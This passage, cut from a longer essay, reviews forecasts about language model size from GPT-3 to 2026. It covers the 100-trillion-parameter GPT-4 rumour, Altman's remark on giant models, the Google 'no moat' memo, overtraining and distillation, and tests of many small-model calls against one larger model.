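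Alberto Romero, a technology writer, later described the claim's spread in *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, an essay and apology for his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. His September 2021 article had stated Feldman's "about 100 trillion" as fact in its headline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meeting, but asked the audience not to repeat what he said there. Romero published a correction in April 2022, but it made little difference. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, two images contrasting GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4 together drew five million views. By January 2023 Altman was calling the number "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

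OpenAI released GPT-4 that March without giving its size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make the forecast about 55 times too high. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, also describes a model of more than a trillion parameters that uses only some of them at a time.

The scaling laws gave good reason to doubt it. Under the 2020 exponent, a 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed about 6,000 times GPT-3's compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have needed nearly four million times GPT-3's compute and two quadrillion tokens of text.

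However, the 100-trillion figure wasn't absurd as an extrapolation of past sizes. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which has data up to 2021, found that language models had been doubling in size every four to eight months. Starting from GPT-3, that gives between 3 trillion and about 60 trillion parameters by March 2023. Julien Simon, in Hugging Face's *Large Language Models* (2021), put the growth at ten times a year and compared it to Moore's Law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip. Simon repeated the 100-trillion figure, but expected diminishing returns and advised companies to use the smallest model that was accurate enough.

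By mid-2022 the trend looked doubtful. In *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied 237 notable systems and again found that model size had doubled about every four months since 2018. But the 27 largest, those with 70 billion parameters or more, showed no upward trend. GPT-3 had been far larger than earlier models, and most of its rivals were in a similar size range. The researchers suggested that each laboratory was building the cheapest model that could beat the existing ones, which gives no reason to keep increasing model size at the old rate.

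### What the forecasters on Metaculus expected

The website Metaculus collects probability forecasts from its users on questions with fixed wording and deadlines. In February 2020, Matthew Barnett asked there whether anyone would train a deep-learning model with 100 trillion parameters before 2026. The community put the chance at 90%, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes in March 2022.

Metaculus gives no reason for the decision, but the timing suggests that it was based on BaGuaLu, a training system for a Chinese supercomputer. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu) presented the system in April 2022 and reported "the capability to train" models with 174 trillion parameters, which falls well short of a finished model. According to The Decoder, the models were mixtures of experts, and the one in the initial test had 1.93 trillion parameters. The forecast is therefore right by the official resolution,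 but that is almost no evidence about the size of models that people could use.

A Metaculus question from January 2023 closed the loophole by covering only dense models of that size, with the same deadline. Forecasters put the probability at 28% and later lowered it to 15%. No such model was publicly known when the deadline passed, so they were right to consider it unlikely.

In December 2022, the Metaculus user RyanBeck opened a question on how many parameters GPT-4 would have. The community's final estimate was 1,765 billion, almost exactly Erdil's figure of 1.8 trillion. The match is weak evidence of foresight because forecasters could revise their answers until January 2025, long after estimates of the real size had leaked. OpenAI never confirmed a number and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, so the forecast can't be scored.

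A Metaculus question from June 2020 about the size of the largest model trained before 2030 has not yet resolved. The current estimate is about one quadrillion parameters, roughly 370 times the size of Kimi K3. A demonstration like BaGuaLu's could come much closer to that size than any model in ordinary use.

### More compute without more parameters

Branwen quickly concluded from Chinchilla that models would stop getting larger. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, posted in May 2022 with a two-year outlook, Branwen predicted that "parameter scaling halts" and that PaLM, Google's new 540-billion-parameter model, would remain the largest dense transformer. Branwen also wrote that scaling as a whole was continuing and that "the curves have not bent", and expected more compute to keep producing better models through more training at about the same size.

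The forecast about dense models was right. *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest publicly known dense models, and no developer disclosed a larger one in the next two years. The forecast holds only for dense models, because GPT-4 passed PaLM in total parameters. Branwen was less accurate about how companies would behave, expecting the technology giants to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's success soon changed that, and Branwen later called this expectation the post's most important mistake.

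The broader expectation that the leading models would keep getting larger held only from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Erdil calculates that if the trend between those two had continued, there would have been models with close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. The leading models that month probably had 200 to 400 billion, and even in 2026 Kimi K3 is only about one and a half times the estimated size of GPT-4.

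The forecast that more compute would keep improving models has done much better. Erdil gives the example of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3, which both include a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta used far more compute to train the later one, and by the end of 2024 an updated version of the same size outperformed the original GPT-4.

Forecasts of ability from this period, by contrast, were too low. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the average prediction of 73 forecasters, made in 2021, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later. Chinchilla had passed both figures by March 2022, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

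## 2023 to 2024: why the leading models became smaller

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the age of "giant, giant models" was ending. According to Fox News, he added, "We'll make them better in other ways."

Altman compared the race to increase parameter counts to chip makers' race to increase clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s. Modern phone chips are far more powerful than the chips of that time, but their clock speed hardly matters. As The Decoder reported, he also said that parameter counts might still grow, and that future systems might consist of several smaller models working together. He cared about the models' capability, regardless of how OpenAI achieved it.

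Cost may have influenced Sam Altman's view that giant models were over. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train. Altman also mentioned physical limits on how many data centres OpenAI could build and how fast.

At the end of May, the start-up Humanloop published a fuller account of Sam Altman's views, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). It called the talk of an end to giant models a misreading. OpenAI's internal data still showed larger models performing better, but the company had made its models millions of times bigger in a few years and couldn't keep up that rate. The models would probably double or triple in size each year from then on. Humanloop took the post down within days at OpenAI's request, according to the Hacker News headlines collected in Plushcap's *Humanloop on HN*.

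This second-hand version is much easier to test because it implies that models would grow from GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters to between 6 and 12 trillion by December 2024.

### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued for small open models, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Patel and Ahmad added that they disagreed with the memo, and that the other researchers they had asked did too. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had circulated the memo inside Google in early April.

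Sernau started from LLaMA, a family of Meta models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, people were running versions of it on laptops and training their own variants. He wrote that they were doing things "with $100 and 13B params that we struggle with at $10M and ...". The 540B model was Google's PaLM. He thought giant models were slowing Google down and urged it to take models below 20 billion parameters seriously. He also predicted that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its policy.

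The $100 figure came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to adjust a trained model. A model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary retraining adjusts 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 256 times fewer, if *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows. Sernau cited reductions of up to several thousand times. Hobbyists could share these corrections and add them together, so their improvements would accumulate, while a company that trained a new giant model from scratch would lose its earlier improvements. He concluded that large models "aren't more capable in the long run" if developers can improve small ones faster.

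Sernau's evidence that small models had already caught up was weak. Vicuna's developers reported that their 13-billion-parameter model, which cost $300 to train, had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, but they used GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau called suspect. People preferred another model, Koala, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, a figure that counts every tie in Koala's favour. People comparing short chats may also miss large differences in knowledge and reasoning.

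The gap was much wider on standard tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared models from this period on four tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, with the best result set at 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, averaged 75.7. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released two months after the leak and far larger than the models Sernau had praised, averaged 39.9.

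Open developers caught up by the end of 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It helped that the best closed models had improved little since GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues point out that this was because OpenAI had designed GPT-4's successors to be cheaper and faster. But Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters were 20 times Sernau's limit. Qwen2.5-72B, the best result for his side of the argument, came close to GPT-4o, but its 72 billion parameters were still more than three times the limit.

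The gap was still fairly small in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI puts the average for 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may overstate what open models can do.

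In both periods, Sernau was right that the leading laboratories couldn't keep their methods to themselves for long, but wrong about small models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which is 150 times Sernau's limit and far too many for a hobbyist to run on a laptop.

He was also wrong about what people would pay for. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. The forecast that open models would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI's is too vague to score because it has no deadline, but it no longer looks far-fetched. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, first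 scored Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 ranked higher, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

### Inferring size from price and speed

Scoring Altman's statement is harder because OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts with GPT-4. In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated the counts from what providers charged and how fast their models generated text.

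The method works because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to generate a token. For a single user, the speed limit is roughly

$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{\text{bytes the chips can read per second}}{\text{bytes of parameters read per token}}$$

Suppose a group of chips can read 20 trillion bytes per second and each parameter takes one byte. A dense model with 200 billion parameters could then generate at most 100 tokens per second, and one with 1.8 trillion could generate at most 11.

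A provider can get around this limit by spreading the model over more chips, but then it pays for more hardware. It can lower its costs by answering many users at once, since one reading of the parameters serves all of them, but each user then waits longer. A provider can therefore make a large model fast or cheap, but needs a fairly small model to offer both. A mixture of experts has an advantage with a single user because the chips read only the chosen experts. But with many users at once, different tokens need different experts, so the chips read most of the model anyway.

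Erdil used an Epoch AI model of these trade-offs to plot the possible prices and speeds for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming that an H200, a leading NVIDIA chip at the time, cost $3 an hour. Erdil then compared the results with the figures in the table.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Estimated parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (original) | $60 | not given | 1.8 trillion |
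| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to about 55 | not given |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100–150 | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | 400 billion |

GPT-4o's price and speed suggested a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so GPT-4o might have anywhere from 100 to 400 billion parameters.

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess, because a very efficient provider might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was charging well above its costs, which would mean that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also slowed down little on very long texts, which likewise suggested a smaller model.

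Both estimates depend on profit margins that outsiders can't see and on a figure for GPT-4 that OpenAI never confirmed. The evidence that models had shrunk is stronger than the evidence for either estimate, because open-weight models with published sizes showed the same thing. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and the updated Llama 3, with 70 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis' index of benchmark scores.

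### Overtraining

Erdil thought the most important cause was the demand that followed ChatGPT. Until then, developers had mostly looked for the cheapest way to train a model of a given quality. Once millions of people used the models every day, the cost of running them mattered at least as much as the cost of training them.

The dates fit this explanation. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. Training therefore ended in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI chose GPT-4's size without knowing how many people would want to use it.

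A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This is called overtraining. It makes training more expensive for a given quality, but every later answer costs less. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when the exchange pays off. For a model with *N* parameters that reads *D* tokens in training and then processes *T* tokens for its users, the lifetime compute is

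$$C_{\text{life}}=6ND+2NT$$

The developer wants the lowest total among all the models that reach the same loss. A worked example needs constants for DeepMind's loss formula, *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. *Chinchilla Scaling* supplies better ones than the original paper, since its researchers found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early:

$$E=1.8172,\quad A=482.01,\quad \alpha=0.3478,\quad B=2085.43,\quad \beta=0.3658$$

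For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, for a loss of 1.974. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the parameter term to 0.1037. The loss then stays the same only if the data term falls to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion tokens.

Training the smaller model therefore takes 7.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations instead of 5.88 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 30% more. After that it saves 70 billion operations on every token it processes for a user. The break-even point is

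$$T=\frac{(7.66-5.88)\times10^{23}}{2\times(70-35)\times10^{9}}\approx2.5\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

Two and a half trillion tokens isn't much for a popular model. In August 2026, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day across all of them, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At that rate, it would process 2.5 trillion in an hour and a half.

Halving the model again would take much more training. A version with 17.5 billion parameters would need about 29 trillion training tokens to match the other two. The next table gives each model's lifetime compute, in units of 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

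| Parameters | Training tokens | After 1 trillion served | After 10 trillion served | After 100 trillion served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | **7.3** | 19.9 | 145.9 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 8.4 | **14.7** | 77.7 |
| 17.5 billion | 29.4 trillion | 31.2 | 34.3 | **65.8** |

The best size depends on how much the model will be used, which the developer has to guess before training begins. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla with any amount of text, because its parameter term alone would be larger than Chinchilla's two terms together.

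The exact numbers are uncertain. With DeepMind's original constants, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only about 2.6 trillion tokens and would take less compute from the start. But those constants also imply an optimal training ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that DeepMind used.

A bigger problem is that DeepMind trained nearly all its models on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example uses 104, just outside that range, but the 17.5-billion one uses almost 1,700.

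To test longer training directly, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, most of them on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter and the smallest on up to 10,000. The loss kept falling throughout and scores on a broad set of tests rose, so small models can keep learning for a very long time. But when they fitted the formula only to the shorter runs, it overestimated how much the extra text would help in the longer ones. The 17.5-billion-parameter model would therefore probably need even more than 29 trillion tokens.

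Small models have a larger advantage in dollars than in compute. Chips typically run at around half their full capacity in training, but may drop to 1% when generating output because most of the time goes to loading parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues calculated that, with 2 trillion tokens of demand, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes only 1.3% more compute over its lifetime than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more.

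Meta trained its models on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, and the gap widened from Llama 2 to Llama 3. It trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, or 214 per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter and more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

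### Distillation

Laboratories can also use a large model to train a small one, a method called distillation. The simplest way is to have the large model, the teacher, write many good answers and then train the small model, the student, on them. Anyone who can send requests to the teacher can do this.

A developer who owns the teacher can go further and train the student on the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary training, the text gives one correct next token at each step. In distillation, the student tries to match the whole range of the teacher's predictions by minimising

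$$-\sum_{v}p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. After "The capital of Australia is", a web page might supply only "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, from which the student also learns that the other two are plausible mistakes and that "banana" isn't. Each token of text then carries more information, so the student can learn more from the same amount.

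Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. Erdil inferred this from how good they were for their size, without direct evidence.

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. The small open model in Sernau's memo had therefore learned partly from the large closed model it was supposed to threaten, which weakens his argument that giant models were a handicap. Training a small model this way requires someone to train a large one first, and the small model has no obvious way to get far ahead of the model whose answers it copies.

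### Chinchilla, reasoning and synthetic data

The move to the Chinchilla rule was a separate cause, and Erdil stressed that it could shrink models only once. After the switch, growing budgets should make models larger again. This was one reason Erdil expected the next generation to match or slightly exceed GPT-4's size.

Reasoning models gave laboratories another reason to want speed. Earlier models were fast enough if they produced text as quickly as a person could read it. A model that writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every visible one has to produce 3,300 tokens for a 300-token answer, which takes 66 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 22 seconds at 150. For the models Erdil studied, this probably mattered less than demand did, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, although laboratories were already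 working on reasoning models.

The last cause was synthetic data, meaning training text that models generate. A laboratory can use a lot of compute to produce each training token, for example by generating many solutions to a problem and keeping the best. This lets it put far more compute into training without adding parameters or changing the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, so it has less reason to use its growing budget to build a larger model. Erdil said laboratories were increasingly interested in synthetic data but gave no figures, so its effect on the models of 2024 is hard to judge.

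### Scoring Altman

Altman's statement had no deadline, but he was describing a change he thought was already happening, so it can be checked from April 2023 onwards. Up to early 2025 he was right. The leading models had become several times smaller than GPT-4 and had improved in other ways. OpenAI released a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but the reception was poor. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025).

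By December 2026 the statement no longer held. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A large training run doesn't prove that a model has many parameters, but GPT-6 Astra's price and speed also suggest that it does. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists an output price of $50 per million tokens and a speed of 39 tokens per second. GPT-4o cost a fifth as much and was about three times as fast, on older chips. Part of the price difference could be profit, but GPT-6 Astra is probably much larger than GPT-4o.

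Altman's statement was therefore right for a limited time, and he has since changed his emphasis. According to The Decoder, he complained in 2026 that a generation of researchers had underestimated scaling.

The forecast in Humanloop's account was wrong. It implied that leading models would have at least 6 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, at least 15 times Erdil's estimates, and at least 24 trillion by December 2026. No publicly known model in ordinary use is close to that size.

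### Still one general model

The leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024, but this is weak support for the idea of many small models, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were small only compared with GPT-4. At 200 to 400 billion parameters, they were 20 to 40 times the usual size limit for a small language model. Each was a general model that could write code, translate and answer questions about law, and both came from laboratories that were already leading. If Erdil is right about distillation, these laboratories also needed larger models to make them.

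Overtraining favours one general model over a team of specialists, because the extra training reduces lifetime compute only if the model is heavily used. Suppose users send 10 trillion tokens. If one 35-billion-parameter model handles all of them, the developer uses 26% less compute over the model's lifetime than with the 70-billion-parameter model. If ten specialists share the work equally, each processes only 1 trillion tokens, and overtraining doesn't reduce lifetime compute for any of them. A developer could avoid this by adapting one trained model to ten jobs with LoRA, but then the specialists are all versions of one general model.

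As the leading models became cheaper, routers also had less money to save. Suppose a small model costs $0.50 per million output tokens and can handle 90% of the work. Sending the rest to the original GPT-4 cuts the average price from $60 to $6.45, while sending it to GPT-4o cuts the price from $10 to $1.45. The percentage saved is similar, but the amount saved per million tokens drops from about $54 to less than $9, and a company has to weigh that against the cost of building the router and correcting the small model's mistakes. Many customers could get most of the savings by switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o without building a router.

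But overtraining and distillation work on models of any size, so the small models of 2024 were also much better than those of 2022. That made Altman's other suggestion, several smaller models working together, more plausible than when he made it. To test it, researchers had to compare many calls to a small model with one call to a larger model on the same budget.

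## 2024 to 2026: many model calls tested against one larger model

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers ran many comparisons of multiple model calls against one larger model, but they often gave the two sides unequal budgets. Basic probability theory explains most of the results.

### Trying more than once

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

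$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50. Researchers call the share of problems that at least one try solves "coverage".

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model solved 15.9% of the bugs with one try and 56% in at least one of 250 tries. The best single-try system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

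If all the bugs had been equally hard, the formula would give 58% coverage after five tries and almost 100% after 250. In a separate test with five tries, the model solved only 30%. Some bugs are much harder than others, so repeated tries soon solve the easier ones but help very little with the rest. Pythia, a family of small open models, shows the same limit. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% coverage on competition mathematics in 10,000 tries, and some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 tries.

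Brown and colleagues also compared costs, using the same agent software for every model.

| Model | Tries per bug | Bugs solved | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had more tries but still cost the least, so a larger budget can't explain its win. But with 236 billion parameters, it isn't a small model. The benchmark's own tests also identified the correct patch among the five, and a developer facing a new bug may not have such tests yet.

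Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, matching computation instead of price. The smaller model had better coverage on formal proofs and two sets of mathematics word problems, while the larger one was almost always the better choice for programming contests.

### Voting

High coverage is only useful to someone who can tell which answer is right. When there is no way to check, the usual method is to take a vote among the answers.

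If a question has two possible answers and each run is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 independent runs is right 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 25% with 11 runs and 2% with 101. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives each wrong answer less often than that, the right answer will win the vote given enough runs.

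With enough votes, the result settles on the model's most common answer, and adding more doesn't change it. Brown and colleagues saw this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct try, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they selected answers by voting or with reward models, which are trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. On more than half the problems, at least one try was correct but the method failed to choose it.

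These calculations also assume that the runs make different mistakes. If every run gives the same wrong answer to the same 15% of questions, no vote can score above 85%. This is a serious problem for runs of one model, because they share all their training. Models from different companies may share mistakes too, because they learn from much of the same text.

### Imperfect checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, but most checkers let some wrong answers through. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones. If a model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

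$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If *f* is 10%, a model that is right 20% of the time reaches 71%, which is less than the 80% a stronger model could get from a single unchecked try. The formula doesn't include the number of tries, so more tries can't close the gap.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this happens in practice. As the checker, they used the limited tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They then used much more thorough tests, written by other researchers for the same tasks, to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Even with unlimited tries, several of these models couldn't match a single try by GPT-4o.

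They then subtracted points for every wrong program that passed the checker. The best number of tries was often below 10, even if computation cost nothing, because problems that take many tries tend to be hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a bug outweighs the benefit of a correct program, the best number of tries for a weak model can be zero.

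Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help weak models a lot. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people. Many agents would have to rely on tests written by a language model, and it is unclear how that would change the results.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

A larger model costs more to train as well as to run, and a fair comparison should count both. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, did this with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and a model with about 14 times as many parameters. They assumed that both models read the same *D* tokens in training, and that the larger one then generates *T* tokens for its users. If the larger model has *M* times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

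$$M+3\,\frac{D}{T}\,(M-1)$$

times as many tokens on each question for the same total compute. The second term is the saving from cheaper training, spread over all the questions. When *M* is 14 and users receive only 0.16 tokens for every training token, the small model gets 258 times as many tokens per question. At 22 tokens for every training token, it gets just 16 times as many.

Snell and colleagues had trained the small model to revise its own answers and a checker to score each step of a solution. On easy and medium problems from MATH, the small model with extra tries often beat the larger model's single answer. The larger model usually did better on hard problems and when users generated a lot of text. Extra tries barely helped on the hardest problems.

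The budgets matched, except that Snell and colleagues left out the 2,048 tries per question they used to measure difficulty. They needed that measurement to choose the best method for each level of difficulty. The result is also less favourable to small models in commercial use than it looks, because popular models generate far more text for users than they are trained on.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme result, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 problems from MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1. A reward model guided the small models by scoring their steps. The best search method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Competition mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because each problem has a short, definite answer and a reward model can be trained to score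 the steps.

### Small models with the benchmark's own checker

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Skurikhin, Taylor and DeBardeleben, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports a result that seems to settle the question in favour of small models. The study tested pairs of cheap commercial models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as using a certain character at least three times. The best pair, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, met every requirement in 97.34% of the prompts, compared with 91.53% for the best single model, gpt-5.4. The pair also cost less per prompt than several of the large models. Neither company publishes the sizes of these models, so "small" here refers to price.

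The comparison was very uneven, though. Both models in the pair answered each prompt, and IFEval's program, which also determined the final score, checked their answers. If both failed, a judge model turned the list of broken requirements into advice and the pair tried again, up to three attempts total. gpt-5.4 had one attempt and no advice. With the same checker and a second attempt independent of the first, it would have reached 99.3%. Real second attempts repeat some of the first one's mistakes, but even a partial gain could have erased the pair's lead.

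The ensembles used many extra tokens. Judging and coordination took 45–47% of their tokens, and another 25–31% went to answers that the system discarded or corrected. The single models used 70–90% of their tokens for the final answer. The ensembles were affordable because their tokens were cheap.

The method is still useful for jobs like producing a file in a strict format, since a program can check the format in real use too. But IFEval doesn't measure whether an answer is true or well argued, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would do on most of an agent's work.

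### Mixing different models

An ensemble can also combine its models' answers into a new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open models in layers. The six answered a request separately, then each read all the answers and wrote an improved one, and one model combined the results, for a total of 13 calls per request. The models were fairly large, and the smallest had 70 billion parameters.

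They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 version. The mixture won 65.1% of its comparisons, while GPT-4o, called once per instruction, won 57.5%. A version with fewer layers won 59.3% and, according to Wang and colleagues, cost less than GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, the full mixture scored 9.25 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

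Wang and colleagues thought differences between the models mattered. Their system, in which one model combined six first-round answers, scored 61.3% when the answers came from six different models and 56.7% when they all came from one.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the comparison but took all six answers from the best of the six models, WizardLM-2-8x22B. This scored 65.7%, while the mixed group scored 59.1% with the same number of calls. Adding weaker models makes the answers more varied but lowers their average quality, and in over 200 experiments Li and colleagues found that quality usually mattered more than variety.

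Wang and colleagues had already reported results consistent with this. In another of their experiments, WizardLM supplied all the first-round answers and scored 63.8%, more than the six models together. Their single-model score of 56.7% is the same as that of Qwen1.5-110B, a weaker model, which suggests that they used it for the comparison.

Li and colleagues then tried three much smaller models, each with a different strength, on general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the best model beat all 13 mixtures they tested. This assumes the developer knows which model is best for each subject, which is what a router is meant to determine. When they combined the three subjects into one test, two of the mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

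The ensembles' gains over a single call were modest. On general knowledge, the best ensemble scored 69.0% and the best model alone scored 66.2%. On mathematics, the scores were 69.8% and 69.6%, and the ensemble made four times as many calls.

AlpacaEval may be a poor measure of general ability. Li and colleagues list a version of Google's Gemma 2 with only 9 billion parameters that won 76.7% of its comparisons on its own, far more than GPT-4o. That model was probably not more capable than GPT-4o in general. Developers can probably train a model to answer in a style that the judge scores highly, so Wang and colleagues' win over GPT-4o is weak evidence about ability.

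### A million steps without an error

Agents have an additional problem because their tasks take many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any error ruins the result, a task with *s* steps succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*s*</sup>. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it has about the same chance of completing 1,000. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it shows why small differences in reliability matter so much in long tasks.

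Voting on each step can reverse this. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

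Their system, MAKER, asks for one move at a time. Each call receives the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle. The system keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

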